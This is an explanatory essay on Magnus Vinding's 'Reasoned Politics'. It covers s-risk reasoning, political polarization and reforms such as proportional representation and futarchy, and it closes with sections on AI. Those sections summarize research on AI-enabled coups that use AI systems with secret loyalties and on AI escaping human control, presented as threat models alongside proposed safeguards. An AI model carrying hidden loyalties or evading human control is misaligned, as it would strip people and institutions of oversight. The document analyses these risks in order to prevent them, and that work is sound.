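# Magnus Vinding's "Reasoned Politics" and the case for better political discourse as a way to reduce suffering risks

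## Why would people trying to prevent future suffering work on politics?

Magnus Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* (2022) is about how people reason in politics and how they could do it better. Vinding argues that people adopt many of their political views to signal loyalty to their own side, usually without noticing. He wants them to argue about values first and then ask which policies the evidence favors. Many writers on political discourse want something similar for the sake of democracy, but Vinding also wants it because he thinks bad politics could lead to enormous suffering in the distant future.

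In 2020 Vinding and Tobias Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which researches how to prevent severe suffering and, above all, suffering risks, or s-risks. An s-risk is a risk of an event that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, another research group in the field, takes this definition from a 2016 essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. The suffering could be a by-product of some other aim, as when a civilization runs simulations so detailed that the minds inside them can suffer. Powerful agents who want others to suffer could also cause it deliberately.

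The Center's founders start from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, whether or not they value other things too. Vinding's version leaves room for individual rights and covers every being that can feel. He estimates that non-human animals make up more than 99.999 percent of such beings on Earth. Readers who reject these views can still use a good part of the book. Vinding pointed out when he announced it that the first two parts, about 20,000 words on political psychology, bias and culture, assume no particular ethics beyond the ideal of basing politics on values and evidence. He relies on suffering-focused ethics when he argues that politics deserves the effort of people who want to prevent the worst futures.

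Baumann developed much of the thinking about risk that argument draws on. The Center on Long-Term Risk published his *Risk factors for s-risks* on its blog in 2019, and he revised it in 2022. In a second essay, Baumann (2020) considers whether improving the political system is a good use of effort for people with these concerns. In November 2022 the Center for Reducing Suffering announced his book on s-risks, *Avoiding the Worst*.

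### The worst outcomes may hold most of the suffering

Vinding's case begins with expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's badness multiplied by its probability. He asks the reader to imagine a five percent chance that humanity increases suffering by many orders of magnitude. That figure and all the numbers that follow here are illustrations.

Suppose there is a 95 percent chance of an ordinary future with 1 unit of suffering and a 5 percent chance of a terrible one with 1,000 units. Expected suffering is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 50.95 units, and the terrible future accounts for 50 of them, about 98 percent. Halving suffering in the ordinary future reduces expected suffering by 0.475 units. Lowering the chance of the terrible future from 5 percent to 4.9 percent reduces it by 0.999 units, roughly twice as much.

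The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the bad future holds ten times as much suffering instead of a thousand, its share of the total drops to about a third. If it holds a thousand times as much but has only a one in 20,000 chance of happening, its share is about 5 percent.

Data supports part of this step. Vinding cites research showing that wars and natural disasters follow a power law, meaning that a few extreme events do most of the damage. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later paper by David Althaus and colleagues (2026), gives a count that fits this pattern. It lists 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, or 68 percent.

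Such records show that past harm clusters in rare events, but we cannot use them to estimate how likely a thousandfold increase is, because nothing like it has ever happened. Vinding relies instead on the theoretical point that if humanity colonizes space, the number of beings who could suffer might grow enormously. He thinks the outcomes worth worrying about may be, say, the worst 15 percent rather than a tiny fraction, and he does not want anyone to neglect present suffering.

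### Acting without knowing which catastrophe is coming

Even if we accept the arithmetic, nobody knows what the worst future would look like. Baumann considers individual scenarios highly speculative, so he looks instead for risk factors, which are conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe without being s-risks themselves. He borrows the idea from disaster prevention. Weak government, for example, can make the aftermath of an earthquake much worse, though it doesn't cause the earthquake.

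Medicine offers a closer parallel, which *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a later essay, credits to Baumann. A doctor can give good advice about smoking without knowing which disease a patient will eventually get. The same reasoning applies to s-risks, but doctors have seen many smokers fall ill, while no one has observed an s-risk. As a result, no one can check whether any proposed factor really raises the odds.

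In chapter nine, Vinding applies the idea to judging policies. He recommends scoring them on three proxies that are easier to assess than future suffering.

- **Cooperation.** Large conflicts cause suffering directly, and they also use up attention and money that could have gone into moral progress. Cooperation lets people with different values strike bargains that leave both sides better off.
- **Better values.** Vinding means greater concern for suffering, extended to every being that can suffer. He thinks preventing worse values may matter even more. Most people already lean at least slightly toward reducing the suffering of others, so values have further to fall than to rise, and a clumsy campaign that makes a few people vindictive could undo the good done by persuading many.
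- **Capacity to reduce suffering.** This covers knowledge, tools and resources, though only selectively. Insight into social science and practical ethics counts in a policy's favor, while a technology that mostly makes atrocities easier counts against it.

Vinding calls his strategy a "bounding approach". Because nobody knows exactly where the danger of each kind of catastrophe begins, people should move away from as many of these dangers as they can, and each generation should strengthen the safeguards. This approach is attractive because a policy can protect against a catastrophe that its designers never thought of. It also explains why Vinding is wary of some measures that would reduce suffering now, since they may do harm in the long run if they provoke a backlash that damages cooperation or values.

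None of the proxies is enough on its own. Two parties that cooperate well can still agree to expand factory farming, which would be disastrous for animals. Baumann raises a similar worry about competent government. If most people's values leave out the suffering of some beings, a political system that serves those values efficiently may still produce bad results by suffering-focused standards. He suggests that this may be a reason to work on values instead. Vinding responds by judging a policy on its combined score, but he gives no weights, so anyone who uses the framework has to decide how to trade off cooperation against compassion.

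### From polarization to dangerous leaders

The argument treats polarization as a failure of cooperation. Political scientists distinguish disagreement about policy from affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust between supporters of rival parties. Baumann's 2019 risk factor combines the two, describing groups that have sharply different values and do not understand one another. He notes that people with very different values can also tolerate each other, and he worries most about cases where they do not.

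Baumann gives several reasons. A powerful faction may override everyone else's moral concerns, including any concern about s-risks. Conflicts between factions may escalate. The more widely values diverge, the more likely it is that somebody holds terrible ones, such as a wish to hurt others out of hatred or revenge. Compromise also breaks down, even though some protections against suffering require only small concessions. A small group that cares a great deal about animals can often win better stunning before slaughter if the political system tries to give everyone something, but it will win nothing from opponents who treat any concession as a defeat. These mechanisms are plausible, but Baumann does not measure any of them.

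Baumann cites research that found affective polarization increasing in the United States and some other countries, but not everywhere. Vinding also takes most of his examples from the United States, such as a 2014 poll in which 27 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans called the other party a threat to the nation's well-being.

The argument is most specific about who gains power. Althaus and Baumann's 2020 essay, "Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors", examines the danger of rulers with malevolent traits, namely psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism (the Dark Tetrad). Vinding draws heavily on it in his chapter on democracy. People with these traits may be more able to gain power because they will cheat and manipulate, and psychological studies suggest that they also want it more. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the standard examples. Malevolent rulers raise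 the risk of war, extremism and global dictatorship, and Vinding considers keeping them out of office a top priority.

Polarization could help a malevolent leader stay in power. Voters who feel threatened by the other side have a reason to overlook warning signs in their own leader. Vinding's example is Richard Nixon, who resigned the US presidency partly because members of his own party turned against him. Vinding suggests that more of them might have stood by him in a more polarized period. He does not claim that Nixon was especially malevolent. The example is a guess about what would have happened, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it.

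One piece of the mechanism has better evidence. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested whether American voters punish candidates who violate democratic principles. In August and September 2018, they showed a nationally representative sample of 1,691 people 16 contests between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature, randomly varying each candidate's party, policies and personal details. In some contests, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as that a governor should ignore unfavorable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Weeks earlier, the vast majority of these same people had correctly rated such practices as undemocratic, so ignorance cannot explain their choices.

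Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 percent, but the loss shrank to 3.5 points when the researchers looked only at the combinations of party and policy that voters usually meet in real elections. Party loyalty was a large part of the reason. When both candidates held neutral positions on democracy, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate, and 54.8 percent still did when that candidate took an undemocratic position. Only about 13 percent of a party's supporters were willing to cross over. Democrats and Republicans behaved much alike, each holding the other party to a higher standard than their own.

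A simple model shows why polarization would have this effect. A voter loses satisfaction as a candidate's policies move away from the voter's own, and loses a further fixed amount if the candidate is undemocratic. On a single issue, the voters who always choose the more democratic candidate occupy a band around the midpoint between the two platforms, with a width of

δ / (α × d)

where δ is how much voters care about democracy, α is how much they care about the issue and d is the distance between the platforms. If the candidates move twice as far apart, the band halves, even though nobody cares any less about democracy. The experiment agreed with the model on this point. When the candidates' policies matched or their differences canceled out, 15.9 percent of respondents deserted the undemocratic one, and the figure fell substantially as the platforms diverged.

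Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for the US House. On the eve of the election, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by mail, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Only voters in politically moderate precincts punished the candidate by voting across party lines, while those in heavily partisan precincts stayed loyal to their party.

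This is solid evidence that partisans forgive their own side, but Vinding's argument needs more. The imaginary candidates bent the rules of democracy, but none of them was a sadist. Respondents' party loyalty was not randomly assigned, so the gap between strong and weak partisans may reflect other differences between them. A penalty of 3.5 points is also enough to lose a close race, so the danger is greatest where one party wins comfortably whatever its candidates do.

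### Whether tyranny is the thing to fear

Even if polarization does help a tyrant, Baumann is not sure that tyranny leads to suffering on a cosmic scale. His 2020 essay describes a possible lock-in, in which particular values or rulers become permanent or very hard to remove. Past totalitarian regimes were local and temporary, but a future one might be neither. In a footnote, however, he warns that totalitarian regimes do not necessarily pose a large s-risk, so people who focus on suffering may have no special reason to prioritize preventing them. He suggests that the danger may come mostly from extremist ideologies that make conflict worse, rather than from how tightly a government controls its citizens, even if the two often go together.

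Althaus and colleagues develop that thought in their 2026 essay on fanaticism. They define ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. They argue that fanatics build totalitarian states more often than totalitarian states produce fanatics. Hitler, for example, laid out his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, years before he took office. By their count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

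Their death tolls do not clearly distinguish the two explanations. They attribute 174 million deaths to fanatical actors and 153 million to totalitarian regimes, but 138 million of those deaths are in both groups. Fanatics without a totalitarian state account for 36 million deaths, and totalitarian regimes outside the fanatical group account for 15 million, which favors their view somewhat. They made the classifications themselves and acknowledge that they are not historians.

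Their survey of 1,084 people in six countries bears more directly on s-risks, because it asked about suffering itself. Some respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, humans should create it to punish evil people forever. They also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should endure unbearable pain, and thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. This suggests that the wish for endless punishment is fairly common, although survey answers require little commitment and few of these people would torture anyone themselves. A ruler who shared that wish would be dangerous in a way that an ordinary dictator might not be.

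One reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Mongols and the European colonizers did terrible harm mainly because they were much stronger than their victims, and that ideology is often incidental. A reply defending the essay said that a mere conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and may be open to a deal. This is a good answer for deliberate cruelty, but a weaker one for suffering that arises as a by-product, which requires only indifference. If the commenter is right, spreading power widely matters more than reducing partisan hostility.

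Althaus and colleagues treat fanaticism as the far end of a continuum, place hyper-partisan activists somewhere in the middle, and include reducing polarization among their remedies. They do not measure how often ordinary partisan dislike turns into fanaticism.

### Why several risk factors together may be worse than their sum

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Baumann names four risk factors: advanced technology, too little effort to prevent s-risks, weak security against people who want to do harm, and polarization with divergent values. He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one.

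Baumann's reason is that a society can often make up for one weakness if the rest of it works well. In a technologically powerful civilization where few people care about suffering but politics still produces fair compromises, he thinks even that little concern could achieve a lot, because the government would try to accommodate it and technology would make many remedies cheap. Without advanced technology, even a bitterly divided society can cause only a limited amount of suffering. Enforcing a few basic rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming others, might prevent the worst outcomes even where values clash.

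The later wording is stronger in tone but less exact. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* predicts "sharply compounding interactions" among risk factors and says the worst expected s-risks are in worlds where several of these factors occur together, but it drops the comparison of four factors with one. Neither version is based on data, and it is hard to see what data could settle the matter.

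In another invented example, the risk is 1 with no factors present, and each factor alone doubles it. If the effects add, four factors bring the risk to 5, which is two and a half times the risk with one factor. If they multiply, four factors bring it to 16, or eight times the risk with one. In the multiplying case, removing polarization cuts the risk from 16 to 8 in a world with all four factors, but only from 2 to 1 in a world where it is the only one. So the argument for working on politics should appeal most to people who expect the other factors, especially powerful technology.

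## What does Vinding propose that people and institutions do differently?

Most political disputes mix the question of what a policy should achieve with the question of whether it would achieve it. Vinding wants people to take these questions one at a time, an approach he calls the two-step ideal. His other proposals, which range from conversation tips to constitutional reform, would either make the two steps easier to follow or protect the freedoms they depend on.

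### Values first, then evidence

In the normative step, people say what they think policy should aim for, such as reducing suffering, increasing total happiness or protecting certain rights. They then defend that aim against the best arguments for the alternatives. Vinding objects to treating values as tastes that nobody can argue about, and he cites studies in which people changed some of their moral views after hearing new arguments.

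In the empirical step, people ask which policies would serve the aim they have chosen. Even someone who believes in strict moral rules usually faces this question, because it takes evidence to know which institutions will uphold the rules. A few values settle the question without data, as when someone opposes a new tax because they think all taxation is wrong. For most values, the answer depends on many facts.

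Both steps require openness. The philosopher Karl Popper held that we can never be certain a scientific theory is true, and he said much the same about moral proposals. Vinding agrees, so he treats any conclusion about values as provisional.

Vinding would like everyone to reason this way, but he doesn't expect everyone to become an expert. Philosophers can inform the public about values, and scientists about effects. People can also listen to several experts whose biases differ. He asks the most of politicians, who should set out their values and evidence somewhere, even if they don't repeat them in every debate.

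The main benefit is that opponents can find out where they disagree. Suppose two people argue about raising the minimum wage. One opposes it because she thinks low-paid workers will lose their jobs, and the other supports it because he thinks their incomes will rise. They share an aim and disagree about a fact, so research on employment could change one of their minds. If she instead opposes it because she thinks the state has no right to interfere in contracts, no employment study will resolve the disagreement, and they need to talk about rights.

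Vinding also expects the ideal to make people more honest with themselves. Someone committed to an aim has a reason to want accurate evidence, because a biased reading of it may lead to a policy that defeats the aim.

### Why people rarely reason this way

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgments usually begin as gut reactions, which people then use reasoning to justify. Vinding recounts a study in which Haidt and colleagues asked people about an imagined case of consensual incest that caused no harm. Participants suggested possible harms, were told that the story ruled them out, and eventually admitted that they had no reason, but they still insisted it was wrong. Haidt's critics reply that reasoning shapes moral judgment more often than he allows. Vinding accepts that it can, and he has to, because the normative step would be pointless if arguments never changed anyone's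 values.

People treat evidence similarly. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2013) gave some people a math problem about whether a skin cream worked, and others the same problem with the numbers relabeled as results of gun control. People who were good with numbers usually solved the skin cream version. But when the correct answer about gun control contradicted their politics, they did little better than people who were bad with numbers. This is motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for a conclusion they already want.

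People often want to believe whatever their side believes. In *Democracy for Realists*, the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels call group attachments "the most important factor" in political judgment. Vinding goes further and suggests that the main motive behind much political behavior is to signal loyalty, so people take positions on issues like climate change or immigration to show which side they are on. People could also be following their party as a sensible shortcut, trusting well-informed politicians who share their values, but one study he cites found evidence against this. Loyalty doesn't explain everything, though, since he also reports that people who lose their jobs become more supportive of welfare spending until they find work again.

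### Changing what earns approval

Just telling people about these biases is unlikely to fix them. Motivated reasoning begins before conscious thought, so people who look for it in themselves will usually find none and conclude that only others are biased. The desire for approval can also discourage honesty. A party loyalist who is 80 percent sure of a core party belief earns more approval by sounding 100 percent sure.

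Vinding therefore wants to change what earns approval. He draws on the writer Kevin Simler, who argues that people would think more carefully if their audience knew about these biases and disapproved of them. People would still try to impress their friends, but by admitting uncertainty and describing opponents fairly. Vinding hopes that a few communities will adopt these norms first and that others will copy them if those communities are well regarded.

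In March 2022, Baumann turned the advice into a short list in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Five recommendations for better political discourse*. Each recommendation includes actions a person can take.

1. Separate empirical and normative questions. Point out when a politician's rhetoric confuses them.
2. Be open-minded. Reward people who admit uncertainty.
3. Resist loyalty signaling. Applaud people who criticize the excesses of your own side.
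4. Embrace nuance. When an issue makes you emotional, notice it and step back before judging.
5. Focus on outcomes that benefit everyone. Look for important policies that the parties are not already fighting over, which the economist Robin Hanson calls pulling the rope sideways.

Most of these behaviors put the person at some disadvantage, which is why approval matters so much. This is clearest for the third, since criticizing one's own side looks disloyal. "We are the reasonable ones" may also become a new group identity. The Center acknowledges part of this problem when it warns that its own community is biased in its own favor.

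### Secure democracy, then improve it

Vinding's first institutional priority is to protect liberal democracy and help it spread, because nobody can follow the two-step ideal where the government punishes open argument. He points to the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 ratings. The 21 countries that scored above 8.8 on civil liberties all scored above 9 on elections, while the 24 countries that scored 0 on elections all scored below 3.6 on civil liberties. We should expect part of this pattern, because the same organization produces both ratings and free elections require some civil liberties. Still, it is hard to find an autocracy that protects free speech well.

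The evidence on peace is more limited. Vinding cites a strong finding that democracies rarely fight one another. But Ginsburg (2014), in *War and Constitutional Design*, summarizes the research as showing that democracies are at most slightly less warlike overall than autocracies, and notes that scholars dispute this. If Ginsburg's summary is right, becoming a democracy mainly reduces a country's risk of war with other democracies.

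Vinding next recommends parliamentary government, in which the legislature appoints the government and can dismiss it. In a presidential system, voters choose the head of government directly, and removing a bad one is usually harder. This matters to Vinding because he worries about malevolent rulers. He relies heavily on Tiago Santos, a political scientist and diplomat who campaigns for parliamentary government. Santos reports that income inequality is 12 to 24 percent higher in presidential countries and that every country in the top 20 of a United Nations development index adjusted for inequality is parliamentary.

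These comparisons are weak evidence of cause and effect, because many parliamentary countries are in Europe and many presidential ones are in Latin America and Africa, and these regions have very different histories. Comparing cities within one country is more useful, because they share most of their laws and culture. Cities where an elected council appoints a manager tend to have less corruption than those with a powerful, separately elected mayor, although the cities may still differ in ways that affect which system they choose.

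Vinding also scores each reform from −10 to 10 for how promising it would be to push for it now. He calls the scores rough personal estimates.

| Reform | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political representation for animals | 7 | Few people work on it, and it can proceed in small steps |
| Parliamentary government and voting reform | 6 | Good evidence, but constitutional change is difficult |
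| Promoting liberal democracy | 6 | Large benefits, but many others already work on it |
| Software that makes political decisions | 5 for research, −3 for adoption | Nobody yet knows which form would be safe |
| Assemblies of randomly chosen citizens | 3 | Might weaken partisanship, but the effects are uncertain |
| Futarchy, which uses betting markets to choose policies | 1 | Little reason yet to think it beats democracy |
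| More direct democracy | 0 | Mixed evidence |
| Extra votes for people who pass a knowledge test | −3 | Those who fail may feel excluded and resentful |

The scores measure what extra effort would add, which is why democracy does not come first. Vinding notes that US institutions were already spending more than two billion dollars a year on promoting democracy when he wrote. The United States has since closed USAID, its main foreign aid agency, so by his reasoning the cause may now deserve a higher score.

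### Betting on policies

Futarchy gets a low score, but it is the closest thing to the two-step ideal as a working institution. Hanson, who proposed it, sums it up as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters elect representatives who design a measure of national welfare, perhaps combining health, income and animal suffering. Traders then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. The government adopts a policy if

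E(W | adopted) > E(W | rejected)

where W is the future value of the welfare measure and E is the market's estimate of it. Suppose traders expect a score of 103 with a new health policy and 101 without it. The government adopts the policy, and years later it pays out the bets on the policy's effects according to the actual score. Had the government rejected the policy, those bettors would have gotten their money back. Traders who let party loyalty distort their forecasts would tend to lose money, so the incentive to be accurate is built in.

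Vinding raises two main objections. The first is that rich people or companies might manipulate the market. Hanson cites evidence that such attempts generally don't make betting markets less accurate, but Vinding doubts this would hold for the most important decisions, where a manipulator could gain a great deal. The second is that people may dislike the system, because they cannot hold a market accountable the way they can a politician, and because feeling that they influence policy seems to make people happier. Both men favor small trials first.

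Futarchy also leaves out much of the first step. Vinding wants people to argue about their values and improve them, but a vote only adds up the values they already have. Baumann's worry about efficient governments that serve poor values therefore applies to futarchy too.

*Reducing Suffering: An Institutional Approach*, which the Center for Reducing Suffering published between late 2025 and May 2026, offers a more modest way to build the two steps into government. It recommends that policy proposals state their factual assumptions separately from their values, and that major policies include long-term forecasts with uncertainty ranges. Other suggestions include training civil servants in ethics and decision theory, testing policies in pilot programs, giving future generations a formal voice, and planning for worst-case scenarios.

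The Center also recommends sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. These clauses make bad laws easier to remove, but they also put good ones at risk. The Center works on institutions partly because institutional changes last, and a law that protects animals would be less likely to last if its supporters had to get it renewed every ten years.

### A worked example: should a country replace winner-take-all voting?

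In a winner-take-all system, the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat. Proportional representation gives parties seats in rough proportion to their votes. To apply the two-step ideal, we first need to say what an electoral system is for. People may want every vote to count equally, or they may want a single governing party that voters can clearly blame and remove. Vinding cares most about his three proxies, especially cooperation, so he asks which system produces less hostility and less war.

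On hostility, he cites Lee Drutman (2021), who found that voters in proportional systems with many parties dislike opposing parties significantly less, and like their own party more, than voters in less proportional systems with fewer parties. One explanation is that two-party politics forces everyone into two opposing camps, while parties that expect to govern together have a reason to stay on good terms. Drutman is an advocate as well as a researcher. *Political Reform Year in Review 2025* (2025), a report from the program where he works, calls the US electoral system "structurally unsound".

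Leblang and Chan (2003) found in *Explaining wars fought by established democracies* that democracies with proportional representation were significantly less involved in wars, by three measures. The electoral system mattered more than any other institution they examined. Make Votes Matter, a British group that campaigns for proportional representation, argues that broad coalitions give more groups the power to block a war.

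Both findings are correlations, and countries with a tradition of compromise may have chosen proportional representation because of that tradition. Military power is another problem, because the United States and the United Kingdom both use winner-take-all voting and have an unusual ability to fight abroad. Few established democracies are available to compare, so a handful of countries can strongly affect the result. Following countries that changed systems, as New Zealand did in the 1990s, would be a better test.

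Proportional representation also carries a risk, because it makes it easier for small extremist parties to win seats. Vinding suggests that the Weimar Republic's presidential emergency powers helped Hitler take control, but it also elected its parliament proportionally.

The evidence gives someone with Vinding's aims a moderate reason to favor the change, though it is stronger for reducing hostility than for preventing war. It also suggests that ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, would bring few of these benefits if each district still elected only one person. A presidential election also has only one winner, so Vinding's long-term goal is proportional representation combined with parliamentary government.

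The two steps also let us see what would change each person's mind. If better studies found no effect on hostility or war, Vinding would lose his main arguments, but the findings wouldn't weaken the case of the person who wants every vote to count equally.

### Would the ideal work?

Critics might object that people are too tribal to reason like this. Vinding replies that universal literacy once seemed impossible too. Reading doesn't come naturally, but societies learned to teach it, and he considers the two steps simpler than fractions. He adds that even partial success would be worthwhile.

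The comparison with learning to read only partly supports his case, because a child who learns to read benefits even if nobody else does, while a partisan who learns to reason fairly may lose friends. If Vinding is right about loyalty signaling, teaching people to reason fairly will not be enough unless others also reward them for it.

Another objection is that facts and values don't separate cleanly. Calling a policy "cruel" both describes and condemns it. Even the empirical step in the example above involves a value judgment, because someone had to decide that hostility between parties was worth measuring. Vinding acknowledges that the distinction is not a strict dichotomy and cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued against one. People can still follow the ideal if they are free to go back and revise their aims as they learn what those aims involve, but they should expect some disagreements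 to fall under both steps.

Arguing openly about values might also make conflict worse. Vinding expects the opposite. He thinks people exaggerate their disagreements to show loyalty, and that open debate would reveal many shared values, including a wish to reduce intense suffering. But people can signal loyalty through statements about values as easily as through policies. Debating first principles could also break up alliances between opponents who support the same policy for different reasons. For example, a religious conservative may support shorter prison sentences because he believes in redemption, and a liberal may support them because she worries about inequality. Vinding's case is mostly theoretical, so it seems wise to discuss values first where people are deadlocked and to leave working compromises alone.

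In Appendix B, Vinding adds a challenge that he admits is speculative: people may prefer to be vague. Someone who states clear values and promises to follow the evidence may have to support a policy that their friends hate. Being vague avoids this conflict, much as vague religious doctrines are hard to disprove. It also protects politicians, because a clear statement of values gives opponents something to attack.

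The first party to explain its values clearly takes all the criticism, while its rivals stay safe by being vague. This is a serious problem for a plan that asks so much of politicians. A rule that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage, which is a good argument for the Center's recommendation that every policy proposal state its values and factual assumptions separately.

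## What would better politics change about AI, and is there time for it?

*Reasoned Politics* has no chapter on AI. AI matters to the argument because advanced technology is one of Baumann's risk factors, since it increases how much suffering a cruel ruler or a bitter conflict can cause. In their 2020 essay on malevolent rulers, Althaus and Baumann warn that such people could cause s-risks if they had transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In his essay on political reform, Baumann argues more broadly that institutions that make poor decisions would also respond poorly to transformative AI.

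Those warnings are about what people might do with AI. Vinding also worries about what people might do to it.

### A ban on creating new kinds of suffering beings

In chapter ten, Vinding lists new kinds of beings that might one day suffer, including sentient machines, lab-grown brain tissue and brains kept alive outside a body. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger fears that people could copy conscious systems rapidly and on a vast scale, so one mistake could produce an enormous number of victims. He therefore recommends banning all research that "risks or directly aims at the creation of synthetic phenomenology" (conscious experience in an artificial system). He also wants more funding for research on the ethics of such systems.

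Vinding adopts the ban as a goal for society. It fits his bounding approach, because it would stop people well before a new technology could multiply suffering. He thinks it may be more achievable than his other large goals for non-human beings, ending the industrial exploitation of animals and helping animals in the wild. Those problems already exist on a huge scale, while the problem the ban would prevent was only a possibility when he wrote.

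That advantage has probably shrunk. Metzinger's wording covers research that merely risks creating experience, and scientists have no agreed test for experience in a machine. A strict reading might therefore cover much of the AI industry, which has a lot of money to defend itself. A law against deliberately building conscious systems would be easier to pass, but it wouldn't cover conscious systems created by accident.

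Vinding acknowledges that it may be hard to specify which new kinds of brains to protect and to convince politicians that any protection is necessary. He suggests starting with scientists and ethicists who work on related questions, because legislators are likely to take them seriously. He advises against outright campaigning, which could look alarmist, and prefers careful arguments about uncertain suffering.

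### Letting software govern

Chapter 14 considers giving software political power. César Hidalgo's "Augmented Democracy" would give each voter a software agent with detailed information about the voter's policy preferences, and these agents would eventually replace politicians. Supporters argue that software can use far more data than any person, so it might eventually outperform people at policy, as it already does at chess.

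Vinding sees the same competence as a danger. Software could be extremely capable without even a minimal concern for suffering, so giving it more power might make a catastrophe more likely. Critics also say such systems are opaque, biased and hard to hold accountable. Defenders reply that existing governments may be worse in all three respects. For these reasons, Vinding favors research on such systems but opposes adopting them now.

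A further problem for anyone who shares his values is that an agent representing its voter perfectly will also reproduce the voter's indifference to animals and artificial minds, which have no agents of their own.

### Vinding expects AI to develop gradually

How much politics can achieve depends partly on how AI develops. Vinding (2022), in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, separates the question of how fast AI will progress from the question of whether one system or many will end up with power, which people often combine. He expects progress to be gradual and widely distributed.

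He gives his fullest reasons in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*. In the first model, human thinking is the main limit on technological progress, and once AI surpasses it, the economy starts to double within months or weeks. In the second model, which Vinding favors, thinking is one bottleneck among many, and manufacturing and energy continue to limit growth even if AI surpasses every human cognitive ability. The models make different predictions for around 2040. The second predicts that growth will roughly follow existing trends. Vinding estimates recent global growth at 2.65 percent a year, which doubles the economy about every 26 years.

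His historical argument is that human brains have not grown in the last 20,000 years, while human technology has changed enormously. He infers that tools and culture had been limiting what people could do. But the comparison is weak evidence about what would happen if the number and speed of minds suddenly increased, because no such sudden increase happened in that period.

He also relies on trends. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021) cites slowing scientific progress, economists' forecasts of declining growth, and supercomputer performance that had fallen behind its earlier exponential trend. Many machines are also near their physical limits. Electric motors, for example, are already about 90 percent efficient. A commenter on the later essay called the motor example cherry-picked. A heat pump operating across a 10°C difference could in theory deliver about 30 units of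 heat per unit of electricity, but current ones deliver about four. Vinding replied that he had not meant his examples to be representative.

He wrote in 2021 that growth in the computing power used for the largest AI training runs did not appear to have continued after 2018. That claim has clearly failed, since companies went on to train models with many times more computing power. This weakens his case for slow progress in AI, though his second model, which is about economic growth, could still hold even if AI becomes very capable. He did not abandon the broader view quickly, and in November 2023 he was still updating *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List*, his collection of arguments against a sudden takeoff.

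The case for politics depends more on Vinding's second prediction, that power will be distributed. If many AI systems share power, laws and social values can influence all of them at once, and nobody has to guess which system will win. Robin Hanson, whom Vinding cites on this point, expects AI to be distributed but also thinks growth could become explosive. So someone can reject Vinding's view of how fast growth will be and keep much of his case for institutions, although those institutions would need to be ready sooner.

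If progress is both fast and concentrated, the general quality of political debate matters less, and the most important questions are who controls the leading AI project and whether anyone can stop them. If an AI system escapes human control altogether, politics can only help through what people did beforehand, such as regulating its developers.

Slow progress is not necessarily safe either. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental advances can weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could gradually remove that need. Vinding says that lock-in could also happen in a slow scenario. Baumann suggests a parallel with the Middle Ages, when kings came and went but feudalism was quite stable for a long time.

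### How a small group could seize power

Later work has made Vinding's concern about malevolent rulers more specific. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describe how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a country. They consider this risk about as important as AI itself taking over, and much more neglected.

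People who attempt a coup today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. The Forethought researchers describe three ways AI could get around this. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone at an AI company could secretly build such loyalty into systems that the military later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, develop weapons or attack computer networks. The researchers think someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

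This analysis supports Vinding's case for keeping people with malevolent traits out of office, since a leader who no longer needs anyone's cooperation faces few limits. But it complicates his case for better political culture, because much of the protection that culture offers depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. Nixon's own party could turn against him, and a parliament can dismiss a prime minister only if the police and army obey it. An AI workforce loyal to one person would make voters' fairness and a parliament's powers much weaker protections.

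Better politics therefore has to take effect before such a workforce exists. Voters can reject dangerous candidates, and legislatures can restrict how governments use AI. The Forethought researchers recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the most capable ones, and buying critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures are much narrower than Vinding's reforms, but a bitterly divided legislature could still fail to pass them, especially if one party expects to control the systems. All of this is a forecast based on reasoning about how such a coup could work, because nobody has yet carried one out.

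AI might also help someone gain power by persuading people. The two-step ideal requires people to respond to arguments, but a persuasive argument can be false. If one side had much better AI than its rivals, it could mislead even a public that listened carefully.

### Has AI become a partisan issue?

Vinding wants concern for suffering to be a common goal and warns against making it a "needless hostage of political strife". If one faction made s-risk prevention its cause, opponents might reject it out of loyalty to their own side. He thinks even a small chance of such a backlash is worth reducing, because it could harm future beings as well as present ones.

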